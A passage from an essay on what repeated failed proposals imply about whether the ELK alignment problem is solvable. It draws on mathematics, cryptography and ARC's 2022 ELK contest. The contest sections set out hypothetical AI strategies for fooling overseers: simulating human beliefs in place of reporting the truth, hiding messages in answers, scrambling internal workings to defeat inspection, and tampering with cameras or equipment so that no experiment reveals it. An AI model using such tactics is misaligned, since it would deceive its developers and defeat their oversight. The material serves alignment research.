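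Wu also studies hard problems that are slow to solve but not impossible, where a new failure can make an old idea look better. When a second approach fails, the solver has more reason to think the problem is hard, and so less reason to blame the first approach for its failure. In one of his examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then goes back to working on both before inventing a third. This supports Demski's advice to return to abandoned proposals when the others get stuck. The first approach is now more likely to be sound, but Wu shows that its expected rate of success has still fallen, because the problem now looks harder.

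### Working proposals that the breaker rejects

A run of failures can also contain successes that nobody recognized. Suppose the breaker wrongly rejects a working proposal with probability *b* (unrelated to the exponent *b* in the work on language models). An attempt then ends the run only if it finds a solution and the breaker accepts it. The probability of this is *q*(1 − *b*), which replaces *q* in the formula. If no solution exists, every rejection is correct, so the probability of the run stays the same.

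With *q* = 0.1 and a perfect breaker, the probability of a solution after twenty failures is 11%. If the breaker rejects nine working proposals in ten, the effective success rate is 0.01 and the probability is 45%. The logarithmic case is less sensitive to this error rate because it already includes very low success rates. The probability after 197 failures rises only from 37% to about 43%.

Christiano's low bar for failure stories raises *b*, so an error rate of 90% is less absurd than it may sound. In the extreme case, a breaker would accept Shah's all-purpose story about an unforeseen circumstance. Then *b* would be 1, and no number of failures would be evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

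Researchers could try to measure *b* by giving breakers a disguised problem that has a known solution and counting how often they reject that solution. Christiano and colleagues applied an informal version of this test to the "banana" reporter. A breaker can also make the opposite error and miss a real flaw. This is dangerous for anyone who builds the system, but it ends the run with a false success instead of adding a false failure to it.

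### Why building is harder than breaking

*q* could be tiny even for a problem that has a solution. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, offer an explanation from the philosophical search for a definition of knowledge. The orthodox view had long been that knowledge is justified true belief, but support for it collapsed after Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. Philosophers proposed replacements, but these soon met counterexamples too, and no definition has won general agreement since. Yet philosophers who can't define knowledge can see almost at once that a counterexample is genuine.

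Baumgaertner and Molyneux explain this by how the tasks are nested. They treat a person's ability to judge a case as a black box that answers yes or no. To check a counterexample, a philosopher compares the box's answer on one case with the theory's. Finding a counterexample may require checking many cases, and finding a theory that has none may require searching for counterexamples to many theories. If every search covers 500 cases and the right theory is the 2,000th tried, finding it takes up to a million checks, while finding a counterexample to one theory takes at most 500.

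If a builder finds a working theory about once in 2,000 attempts, *q* is 1/2,000, and a solvable problem would still be unsolved after 197 proposals about nine times in ten. Builders also publish before they have finished searching. In one of the paper's examples, a philosopher publishes a definition in good faith, and months later someone finds a case the philosopher hadn't considered. Most entries on a list of broken proposals are likewise guesses that have passed only some of the checks they need.

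This makes a low *q* unsurprising but doesn't establish how low it is. Baumgaertner and Molyneux allow that a lucky theorist may pick a working theory at once, and that a skilled one will try promising theories first. They also assume that people can check a counterexample quickly and reliably, which is doubtful for alignment, as Shah's exchange with Christiano showed. Even for knowledge, their account explains why a correct definition would be hard to find but doesn't show that one exists.

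### What failures alone can settle

Baumgaertner and Molyneux go on to write the three tasks in logical notation, where Falsify(*x*, *y*) means that case *x* is a genuine counterexample to theory *y*:

- Checking a case *c* against a theory *t*: is Falsify(*c*, *t*) true?
- Breaking a theory *t*: is there an *x* for which Falsify(*x*, *t*) is true?
- Building: is there a *y* for which Falsify(*x*, *y*) is false for every *x*?

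Skill reduces the work within a level but can't remove the gap between levels. Even a builder who picks the right theory first must check every case to confirm it, which is the most work a breaker could need to do on one theory.

No one can check every case when the cases are endless, but a researcher might still be able to follow a rule that is sure to reach the right answer eventually, even if the researcher never knows that it has. Formal learning theory studies such rules, and Baumgaertner and Molyneux connect their account to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) uses the example of an ornithologist who asks whether all ravens are black. The claim that they are is refutable, meaning that if it is false, some observation will eventually show this, but it is not verifiable, because no finite number of black ravens proves it. Even so, an ornithologist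 who answers "yes" until a raven of another color turns up will end with the right answer whether or not the claim is true.

No finite number of checks can certify a worst-case solution, since the next case might break it. If one test could, "this problem is unsolvable" would be like "all ravens are black", and a researcher could assert it until somebody found a solution. For situations without such a test, the encyclopedia gives a theorem that a rule sure to settle on the right answer exists only if each possible answer amounts to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". "A solution exists" has this form, since it means that the first proposal works, or the second works, and so on. "No solution exists" does not have this form when proposals succeed or fail independently of one another.

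No rule that outputs "solvable" or "unsolvable" as the checks come in is guaranteed to settle on the right answer. For any such rule, there is a possible sequence of results in which the first proposal survives every check until the rule outputs "solvable". A counterexample then breaks that proposal, and other proposals fail one after another until the rule outputs "unsolvable". The next unbroken proposal survives until the rule switches back, and the pattern repeats. If the rule ever stops switching, it is stuck on a wrong answer, either "unsolvable" while a proposal survives forever or "solvable" while every proposal fails. If it never stops switching, every proposal eventually fails and the problem is unsolvable, but the rule never settles on that answer.

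The updating formula avoids this trouble by assuming that people would recognize a working proposal when they saw one, so it can give a sensible probability but not a guarantee. According to the encyclopedia, background knowledge can allow observations to settle a question that they otherwise could not. For ELK, the useful knowledge would be a reason why many proposals fail together.

### What the formula leaves out

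The formula gives every attempt the same *q*, but researchers can learn from earlier attempts, as Lynch and her colleagues did from their failed proofs. A version that allows for learning gives each attempt its own success rate and replaces (1 − *q*)ⁿ with the product of the individual chances of failure. Suppose the rate is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point each time, reaching 20% on the twentieth. Twenty failures then lower the probability of a solution from 50% to about 9%, compared with 45% if the rate had stayed at 1%. Continued failure is therefore stronger evidence against a solution if researchers really were getting closer.

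The researchers may also have tried their best ideas first. If the rate falls from 20% to 1% over the same twenty attempts, the product and the 9% stay the same, but nearly all the evidence comes from the early failures, and the twentieth adds almost nothing. They cannot tell these two histories apart by counting failures, and their own sense of progress is an unreliable guide.

The formula also assumes that "a solution exists" is either true or false. But if a problem is stated as loosely as the 2021 version of ELK may have been, a proposal might count as a solution on one reading and a failure on another. If the breaker can choose the reading, every proposal fails, just as it would if the problem were unsolvable. If a researcher starts with a 40% probability that the problem is solvable, 40% that it is unsolvable and 20% that it is too vague to be either, then on the logarithmic assumption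 197 failures change these to 28%, 48% and 24%. "Unsolvable" remains twice as probable as "too vague" however many proposals fail, so only a more exact statement of the problem can distinguish the two.

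## What long runs of failure have meant in mathematics and cryptography

All the figures so far start from a 50% chance that a solution exists. With 197 failed proposals and the logarithmic assumption, a starting probability of 25% falls to 16%, one of 50% falls to 37%, and one of 75% falls to 64%. The starting probability matters more than all 197 failures, so it needs its own justification. Alignment researchers have argued for both fairly high and low starting probabilities. Problems that mathematicians and cryptographers have since settled offer a rough test of both.

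### Christiano's reasons for optimism

Christiano's 25–50%, from 2021, is the chance of finding a strategy that nobody can break. He put the chance that the task is possible at all at about 50%. Together, the two figures imply that if a good strategy exists, researchers have at least an even chance of finding it. (His 10% from 2026 is for one approach with a deadline, so it replaces neither figure.)

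In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano says that his 50% estimate comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. His most general reason is that it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a theoretical problem or to get a clear picture of why nobody can. He counts almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science as theoretical problems, and he thinks worst-case alignment looks more like one of these than like a messy practical problem. It could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), but he thinks problems that hard are rare.

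This claim is about how often problems get settled, not whether they turn out to be solvable or impossible. Christiano's optimism also depends on the argument that if worst-case alignment were impossible, there would be a good chance that somebody could say why, and he had not yet seen a good reason. This reasoning is sound, because failed attempts to show that a problem is impossible are evidence for a solution, just as failed proposals are evidence against one. But the strength of that evidence depends on how quickly people find the reason when a problem really is impossible.

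He also cites his own progress. Ten years earlier the project had seemed nearly hopeless to him, but he had since come to believe that AI assistants could help people judge things beyond their own ability, and that imitative generalization might fix that idea's main remaining weakness. He admits that much of this was rediscovery of what others knew. The same post also contains failure stories for both ideas, which further weakens the evidence.

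His last main reason is a feeling that egregious misalignment must be avoidable. He compares such misalignment to a program for unzipping files that starts recording the user's keystrokes when given a malicious file. A programmer should be able to prevent that, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He doesn't have the same feeling about building a bridge that must stand even in the worst case.

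### The burden of proof and the feeling of impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody has shown that people can control advanced AI, and that the burden of proof lies with those who say it is possible. He also collects arguments and impossibility results from several fields as evidence that full control cannot be achieved.

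Because nobody has proved that control is possible, it may be wise to require developers to show that they can control a dangerous system before they build it, even if control is probably possible. Drug companies have to show that a new drug is safe even when most similar drugs have been. But the missing proof is only weak evidence that control is impossible. Nobody has a general proof of impossibility either, and if one missing proof were strong evidence, the other would be too.

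Yampolskiy is also asking about full control of an AI more capable than people, while Christiano is asking about an AI that doesn't deceive its developers or resist correction. Full control is the more demanding goal, so somebody could consistently give it a low probability and Christiano's goal a high one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, argued in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008) that a problem can feel impossible simply because people don't understand it well enough to see a route to a solution. This makes the apparent hopelessness of a problem a weaker reason for pessimism. But ignorance can also make an impossible problem feel possible, as it has for generations of amateurs who thought they had trisected the angle with compass and straightedge. Christiano's feeling that misalignment must be avoidable could be mistaken for the same reason.

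### Two problems that were impossible

Greek geometers of the fifth century BC could cut any angle in half with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and they wanted to cut any angle into three equal parts with the same tools. More than 2,200 years later, in 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no method works for every angle.

The idea that ended the run was to turn drawing into algebra. Each step with ruler and compass finds where lines and circles cross, which amounts to solving an equation no harder than a quadratic. Starting from a length of 1, a geometer can therefore reach only lengths that come from arithmetic and repeated square roots. The simplest equation with whole-number coefficients for such a length always has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees would produce a length equal to the cosine of 20 degrees, which satisfies

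8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0

This equation does not factor into simpler ones with whole-number coefficients, so the degree is 3 and no sequence of steps can produce the length.

In 1800, an observer judging whether ruler and compass could trisect every angle had more evidence than the long run of failures. The Greeks had trisected angles with extra tools, such as a ruler with two marks on it, so people knew that the difficulty came from the restriction on tools. They also knew from Descartes's 1637 work on geometry that trisection leads to a cubic equation. The length of the run was less reliable evidence. The Greeks could draw regular polygons with three and five sides using ruler and compass, but for about 2,000 years nobody found a way to draw one with any other prime number of sides. Then in 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that it was possible for 17 sides.

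The search for a formula for the quintic, the general equation of degree five, was shorter. By 1545 Italian mathematicians had published formulas for degrees three and four that solve an equation by radicals, meaning they use only arithmetic and root extraction on its coefficients. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a proof that no such formula exists for degree five, but it had a gap, which Niels Henrik Abel closed in 1824.

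They asked what happens to a formula when the solutions of the equation trade places. The coefficients stay the same under every rearrangement, so a formula has to break this symmetry step by step until it singles out one solution. Extracting a root breaks it only partly, because if a quantity stays the same under rearrangements A and B, any root of it stays the same under the combination "do A, do B, undo A, undo B". With three or four solutions, the rearrangements built from such combinations run out after a few rounds, but with five they stop shrinking at a set of 60, and extracting more roots doesn't break the symmetry any further.

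Mathematicians also had a reason to doubt that the quintic had a general solution. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange worked out why the known methods succeed for lower degrees. They replace the original equation with a helper equation, which has degree 2 for a cubic and degree 3 for a quartic. For a quintic, the helper equation has degree 6, which is higher than the degree of the quintic itself. This explained why the existing methods stopped at degree 4, though other methods might still have worked. In 1799 Gauss wrote that after so much fruitless effort, a general solution looked more and more likely to be impossible.

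Such a warning doesn't always come, and a single counterexample can end a run of failed proofs. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position given by polynomials. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant (a measure of how much it stretches volumes) is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Zucker writes in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that the conjecture dates in this form from 1939 and is famous partly for the many claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

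In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. This means that every proof attempted over the previous 87 years was bound to fail. Mathematicians can check the counterexample by hand, but The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* compares finding it to searching for a needle in a haystack.

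### Hardness hypotheses that turned out false

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −3, 1 and 2 do. Trying every triple takes about *n*³ steps. The textbook method sorts the list. For each number, it then looks for two others that bring the total to zero, moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. Each search takes about *n* steps, so the whole method takes about *n*².

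All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The textbook method tries each point as a stopover between each pair, which takes about *n*³ steps.

For decades nobody found a substantially faster method for 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), and computer scientists turned this failure into two hypotheses. They conjecture that, for any fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SUM in *n*^(2−ε) steps, and none solves APSP in *n*^(3−ε) steps.

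*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, includes the reasons Gasarch gave two years earlier for believing the conjectures in its title. One was that many people had tried and failed to disprove them, which he considered worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He also listed his own opinion. He had a better argument for P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm for one well-known problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. He knew of no similar theorem for 3SUM or APSP, and wished there were one.

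Both hypotheses were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presented algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude had discovered the key algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

The gain has no practical value. For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is about 1% less than *n*². Halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, even without the enormous constants the notation omits. The best earlier algorithm for APSP saved more at realistic sizes, a factor of roughly 2^√(log *n*), or about 22 for a million points if its unstated constants equal 1. But as *n* grows, that factor eventually becomes smaller than any fixed positive power of *n*, so the exponent stayed at 3. The hypotheses ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, so a reduction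 of 0.0005 is enough to refute one.

The new algorithm relies on earlier work that showed how to convert 3SUM and APSP into a problem about triangles in sparse networks. Researchers had done this to argue that the triangle problem must be hard too, and many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and the conversions then produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems. These problems had looked like separate evidence of hardness, but progress on all of them depended on the same missing idea.

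The method adapts a 1982 algorithm for multiplying matrices so that it skips entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. A list of failures like these doesn't show whether an approach is hopeless or only needs a different identity.

Before October, there was already some evidence that 3SUM might not need about *n*² steps. Researchers had proved that it does only for restricted kinds of algorithm. An algorithm can solve 3SUM with about *n* log² *n* comparisons of a certain kind between sums of the input numbers, if its other work isn't counted. Given the right evidence, a checker can also confirm either a "yes" or a "no" answer in about *n*^1.5 steps. These results didn't produce a faster algorithm, but they showed that some natural reasons for expecting *n*² steps were wrong.

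The exponential time hypothesis is a reason not to conclude from this that an alert observer would have seen the refutations coming. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The 1999 hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. A stronger version covered longer conditions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams noted that satisfiability in general had none of the encouraging signs that 3SUM and APSP had, and thought that refuting its hypothesis might take other techniques.

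Before the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm also refutes the stronger version. All three problems had faster algorithms, although only two had shown the encouraging signs.

### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but people who read the code can't tell how it works. In the most natural version of this goal, the rewritten code must reveal nothing that somebody couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

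"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one the obfuscator started from. The paper showed that an obfuscator with unlimited computing time could meet this goal, so the goal was at least not self-contradictory.

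Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate obfuscator for general programs in 2013. It relied on multilinear maps, a new tool for multiplying several hidden numbers and checking whether the result is zero. The check leaked more information than the designers intended. From 2015, cryptanalysts used such leaks to break proposed multilinear maps and then several of the obfuscators built on them. Designers repaired their schemes, and cryptanalysts broke many of the repairs. This closely resembled the builder-breaker game, except that other experts could check each attack line by line.

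In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction and proved it secure under four well-studied assumptions. The construction needs only bilinear maps, an older tool that multiplies hidden numbers two at a time.

During the seven years of broken candidates, an observer could have seen that the failures had a common source in the multilinear maps, and that designers needed less and less from those maps. From 2016, researchers reduced how many hidden numbers the maps had to multiply together, first to a fixed number, then to five and then to three. The number of broken candidates kept growing during this time, which on its own would have suggested that the field was making no progress.

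The success also depends on the four assumptions, each of which is that some problem is hard. Cryptographers believe these assumptions largely because nobody has found a fast algorithm for the problems. Computer scientists had the same kind of evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis.

### What lists of conjectures can show

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so counting them cannot give a base rate. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) takes a more systematic approach, using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The data fitted a constant chance of about 1% a year that an open conjecture would be settled, which means an average wait of 100 years, but Hisano and Sornette could not rule out several other patterns. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a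 page by the research group AI Impacts, fits a half-life of 117 years to a similar list, which means an average wait of about 169 years.

At these rates, mathematicians would settle only 3% to 5% of conjectures within five years, which is about how long researchers have worked on ELK. Five years of failure would then be almost no evidence that a problem is unsolvable. The rates also seem to be evidence against Christiano's claim that people can usually solve a theoretical problem or explain why they can't.

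But selection distorts both comparisons. A conjecture settled quickly rarely becomes famous, so the lists exaggerate how long a typical problem lasts. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures that took a moderate time to settle. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would bias the lists in the other direction. Christiano's claim covers all the ordinary questions that theorists answer in a month, which no list of famous conjectures includes.

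The rate of progress also changes. Hisano and Sornette estimated that the number of new conjectures tripled every 55 years, roughly in line with world population. With many caveats, they gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024, and it is still open. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. That is six times the number of settled conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's data, which go back to 1600.

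Experts did not foresee the change either. One of OpenAI's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof within five years, in 2016 within ten, and in January 2026 within 10 to 20.

None of these sources shows how often conjectures turn out to be false. Hisano and Sornette count both proved and disproved conjectures as solved, and Bergal doesn't separate the two either. Leech and colleagues classify 21% of OpenAI's results as counterexamples, but the other 79% include general proofs that a conjecture is false.

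There is only a small sample of resolved claims that a problem is hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be fully confident in the strong exponential time hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture, though he thought a disproof was unlikely in the near future. Ten years later, within one month, the first turned out to be false and the second true. Gasarch grouped these two with 3SUM and APSP as four of his favorite assumptions, and counted one of the four as true.

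This sample is biased towards refutation. A single fast algorithm refutes the claim that none exists, but computer scientists lack the tools to prove most such claims. The Unique Games Conjecture was easier to confirm because it only compares the difficulty of one problem with that of others. Most true claims of hardness stay open, so they are missing from the sample.

### Where a loosely stated alignment problem fits

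| What people kept failing to do | Length of the run | What observers could know beforehand | Was it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trisect any angle with ruler and compass | Over 2,200 years | The problem leads to a cubic, while the tools handle quadratics | No |
| Solve the general quintic by radicals | About 250 years | Known methods lead to a harder equation | No |
| Prove the Jacobian conjecture | 87 years | Claimed proofs kept having errors | No |
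| Solve 3SUM or APSP with a smaller exponent | Decades | Proofs of hardness covered only restricted algorithms | Yes |
| Solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps for every *c* above zero | 27 years | Few encouraging signs | Yes |
| Obfuscate general programs in the weaker sense | 7 years | Failures came from one component, and designs needed less of it | Yes, if the assumptions hold |

The longest runs of failure here ended in impossibility, but there are so few cases that this could be chance, and the 17-sided polygon is an exception. Trisection and the quintic differ from the problems that had solutions in two other ways. Both allowed only a short, fixed list of steps, and in both somebody had explained why the known methods stopped where they did. An algorithm for 3SUM could use any technique, including one from an area that most people working on the problem had no reason to search. The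 Jacobian conjecture shows that a run of failures can mean impossibility even when nobody has explained why the known methods fail, so the lack of an explanation is not strong evidence that a solution exists.

When a problem can be solved by any method, the failure of even a thorough search with one method is little evidence about the others. Mathematicians have long asked how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the proven minimum from four to five with a network of 1,581 points. Gasarch (2026) expected the next improvement to come from a cleverer search for a larger network, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. OpenAI's model instead raised the minimum to six with an argument about colorings whose regions have well-defined areas.

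ELK, as Christiano and colleagues stated it in 2021, is like 3SUM in that it does not restrict the methods allowed, so a builder may propose any training strategy. The human simulator explains why one strategy after another fails, somewhat as Lagrange's work did. But Lagrange studied a fixed set of methods, and a list of broken ELK proposals does not show which strategies the explanation covers.

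A loosely stated alignment problem is less precise than any problem in the table, all of which had exact statements by the time somebody settled them. It is closest to obfuscation before 2001, when "hide how a program works" covered one goal that nobody can achieve and another that cryptographers probably have achieved since. Anyone who gave a single probability that obfuscation was possible was averaging over two questions with different answers.

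For a problem in that state, history gives no good reason to start with a probability of a solution near 0% or 100%. Christiano's 50% is defensible as an admission of ignorance, and so are 30% and 70%. Starting far outside that range requires a reason specific to the formulation, such as an argument like Lagrange's or a component that designers need less of each year. The starting probability should also fall as the formulation gets more demanding. A strategy that works in every plausible case also works in most of them, so the worst-case problem can't be more likely to have a solution than the version that tolerates rare failures.

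## Finding one counterexample that defeats a whole class of proposals

A researcher has to find out whether the broken proposals failed for the same reason before making an argument like Lagrange's, which covered a whole kind of method. The best evidence that they did is a general counterexample, a single construction that defeats every proposal in a stated class. Demski advises breakers to look for counterexamples that rule out many similar proposals at once.

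### From a list to a class

The search has five steps:

1. Make a table with the proposals down the side and the counterexamples across the top. Test every proposal against every counterexample, not only the one that somebody invented for it.
2. Group the proposals that fail for the same reason, even if the stories differ. A hacked camera and a fake diamond may be one reason.
3. Describe the class that each group belongs to, precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether a new proposal is in it.
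4. Try to write a recipe that turns any member of the class into a case in which that member fails. The recipe may use only the property that defines the class.
5. Look for a member that survives the recipe. If there is one, narrow the class or repair the recipe.

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide that grew out of conversations with Christiano, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how mathematicians come to give up on a method. The method solves some cases of a problem, and people realise that it depends on a property of those cases. They then find cases without the property. Once they can definitely trace several failures to its absence, they stop trying to modify the method. The guide also warns against dropping an algorithm because it seems "intuitively broken", and recommends turning that intuition into an exact statement of what goes wrong.

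One of its toy models shows what a recipe looks like. Two cameras watch the vault. Let *d* mean that the diamond is there, let *h* mean that somebody has hacked the cameras, and let *x* and *y* mean that the first and second camera show a diamond:

- *x* = *d* or *h*
- *y* = *d* or *h*

Suppose a method has to identify which of the predictor's variables stands for the diamond, given only these formulas without the labels. Swapping *d* and *h* leaves both formulas unchanged, so whichever variable the method picks, there is a world in which that variable stands for the hack. This defeats every method that uses only the formulas, including those nobody has invented. A method that picks at random is still wrong half the time.

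The next step in the guide is to look for structure that the toy model lacks. If each camera needs its own hack, the formulas become *x* = *d* or *h*₁ and *y* = *d* or *h*₂. Only the diamond then affects both cameras, and a method could use that to identify the diamond. The recipe therefore depends on a single hack that fools all the cameras, so a builder knows to challenge that assumption.

### The ELK contest

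ARC's contest produced a list long enough to group. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 197 proposals arrived in January and February 2022. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It then organised the results by counterexample. Nine main families came out of this:

| Proposal | What breaks it | Does a human simulator do the cheating? |
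|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A reporter that picks at random among the situations evaluators would think possible | Yes |
| Penalize reporters whose workings help to predict human beliefs | A reporter with scrambled workings | Yes |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | A reporter that hides messages in its answers | Yes |
| Penalize abrupt changes in the answers | A predictor in which a tiny internal change can stand for a large change in the world | Yes |
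| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | Cases where the evaluators' beliefs depend on less of the predictor than the truth does | Yes |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | A compressor that keeps only what evaluators would believe | Yes |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the consequences | A reporter that detects the change and invents plausible consequences | Yes |
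| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor that acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting | Partly |
| Let the predictor hand work to an AI that reasons in human concepts | A predictor that gets the work done by describing an invented situation | No |

Seven smaller families, such as training in simulated worlds and adding sensors, bring the total to 16, which together cover about 90% of the submissions. ARC said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The winning entries converged too, with 16 of the 29 that ARC lists by family proposing to reward the reporter for helping another AI. The contest therefore counts as closer to 16 attempts than to 197 in the updating formula, which raises the logarithmic figure for a solution from 37% to 43%.

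To win a prize in ARC's contest, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker would need to assume something new. About one proposal in six met this standard in ARC's judgment, so none of those counterexamples defeated every proposal. The figure is rough. ARC said it made many fuzzy judgment calls and used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

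### What the human simulator defeats

The first three families in the table are one long exchange between builder and breaker. When two situations produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the builder rewards answers that vary with the predictor's state. The breaker responds with a simulator that works out which situations the evaluators would consider possible and chooses one using the predictor's state as a random seed, so its answers vary but have nothing to do with the diamond.

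Random answers should be useless to anyone else, so the builder next rewards the reporter for helping a second AI, for instance to guess the numbers inside the predictor. A simulator can still pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions on which the evaluators have no opinion. The builder can restrict the answers to a few options and require them to be consistent. The breaker must then assume that the consistency checks leave some questions open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but wherever tampering is possible, the checks also leave many relevant questions open, including whether anyone has tampered. ARC regarded the breaker's extra assumption as substantial, so it awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

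Proposals in the second family look inside the reporter for signs that it models human beliefs. The breaker responds by obfuscating the simulator so that nobody can adapt it to predict anything else about people. Indistinguishability obfuscation would do this, and ARC thinks much simpler scrambling would be enough against the actual proposals.

A simulator that randomizes, hides messages or scrambles itself does more work than a plain one. Training still favors it over the honest reporter if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's concepts, because the extra work doesn't close the gap. Most of the counterexamples depend on this gap, which is the property in Tao's sense. A builder who could make simulation slow or complex, or show that it must be, would revive several families of proposals at once. ARC concedes this in its reply to proposals that use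 AI assistants. The simulator must then imitate people who have a great deal of AI help, which might be too slow or too complex, but nobody had an argument that it would be.

The contest rules list this premise among nine features that make ELK hard. For example, the mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's can be arbitrarily severe, and the AI may be able to predict what people will believe before it works out what is true. ARC asked that a new approach either work in a world with all nine features or come with an argument that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with each other. A world with all nine is a candidate for a general counterexample. Any counterexample has to be consistent, and the second option lets the builder argue that this one isn't.

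Some families also depend on how the predictor stores what it knows. The proposal to penalize abrupt changes uses the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera. The thief takes one second on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "there". Penalizing large changes in the answers when the predictor's state has barely changed should therefore favor honesty.

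But suppose the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the single word "not" makes the list describe a very different world, so the honest reporter's answers change a lot even though the list barely does. The same predictor causes difficulties for two other families of proposals, though the three look unrelated. It defeats the proposal to let the reporter read only a fixed part of the network, because a sentence's position in the list may depend on the order in which the AI noticed things. It is also a problem for the seventh family, which won Demski a prize, since changing one fact cleanly requires knowing where the predictor keeps it.

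The human simulator does not break the last family in the table. If the predictor must pass part of its reasoning to a helper AI that thinks in human concepts, a simulator gains nothing, because it has already done that reasoning. The breaker instead has the predictor describe a fictional room with a computer in the corner, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The helper works out what the computer will output, so the predictor gets useful work from it without reporting anything true about the vault.

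Proposals to catch tampering with better evidence also need several different counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* begins with a proposal to add sensors whose readings are shown to the evaluators but not used to train the predictor. A better human simulator defeats this by predicting all the sensor readings and what people would conclude from them. A proposal to run experiments afterwards fails because the AI may have tampered with the equipment so thoroughly that no experiment would reveal it.

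The builder can then ask how few steps it takes to produce signs of tampering, hoping that a tampered vault needs fewer than an untouched one. Suppose an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering leaves a state that takes *N* steps to undo. Simple tampering takes 200 steps, and undoing it takes 10. But undoing 2,200 steps of tampering takes 210, more than the 200 needed to tamper with an untouched vault, so the worst state looks like the safest.

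Another proposal is to look for visible tampering that resembles the hidden kind. The breaker imagines an AI that first installs a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan then produces no tampering, so there is no visible tampering to compare with the hidden kind.

ARC describes one tactic, "get what you train for", that comes close to a recipe for finding counterexamples to all training strategies. Given any loss, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers to minimize that loss. If the loss depends only on the answers and on what evaluators think of them, the human simulator is such a model. Friedl and colleagues later formalized this argument. If the loss also depends on the model's internal workings, the breaker has to show separately that a cheating model would do well on that part. ARC suspected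 that a solution to ELK would need such a loss.

### The search for a definition of knowledge

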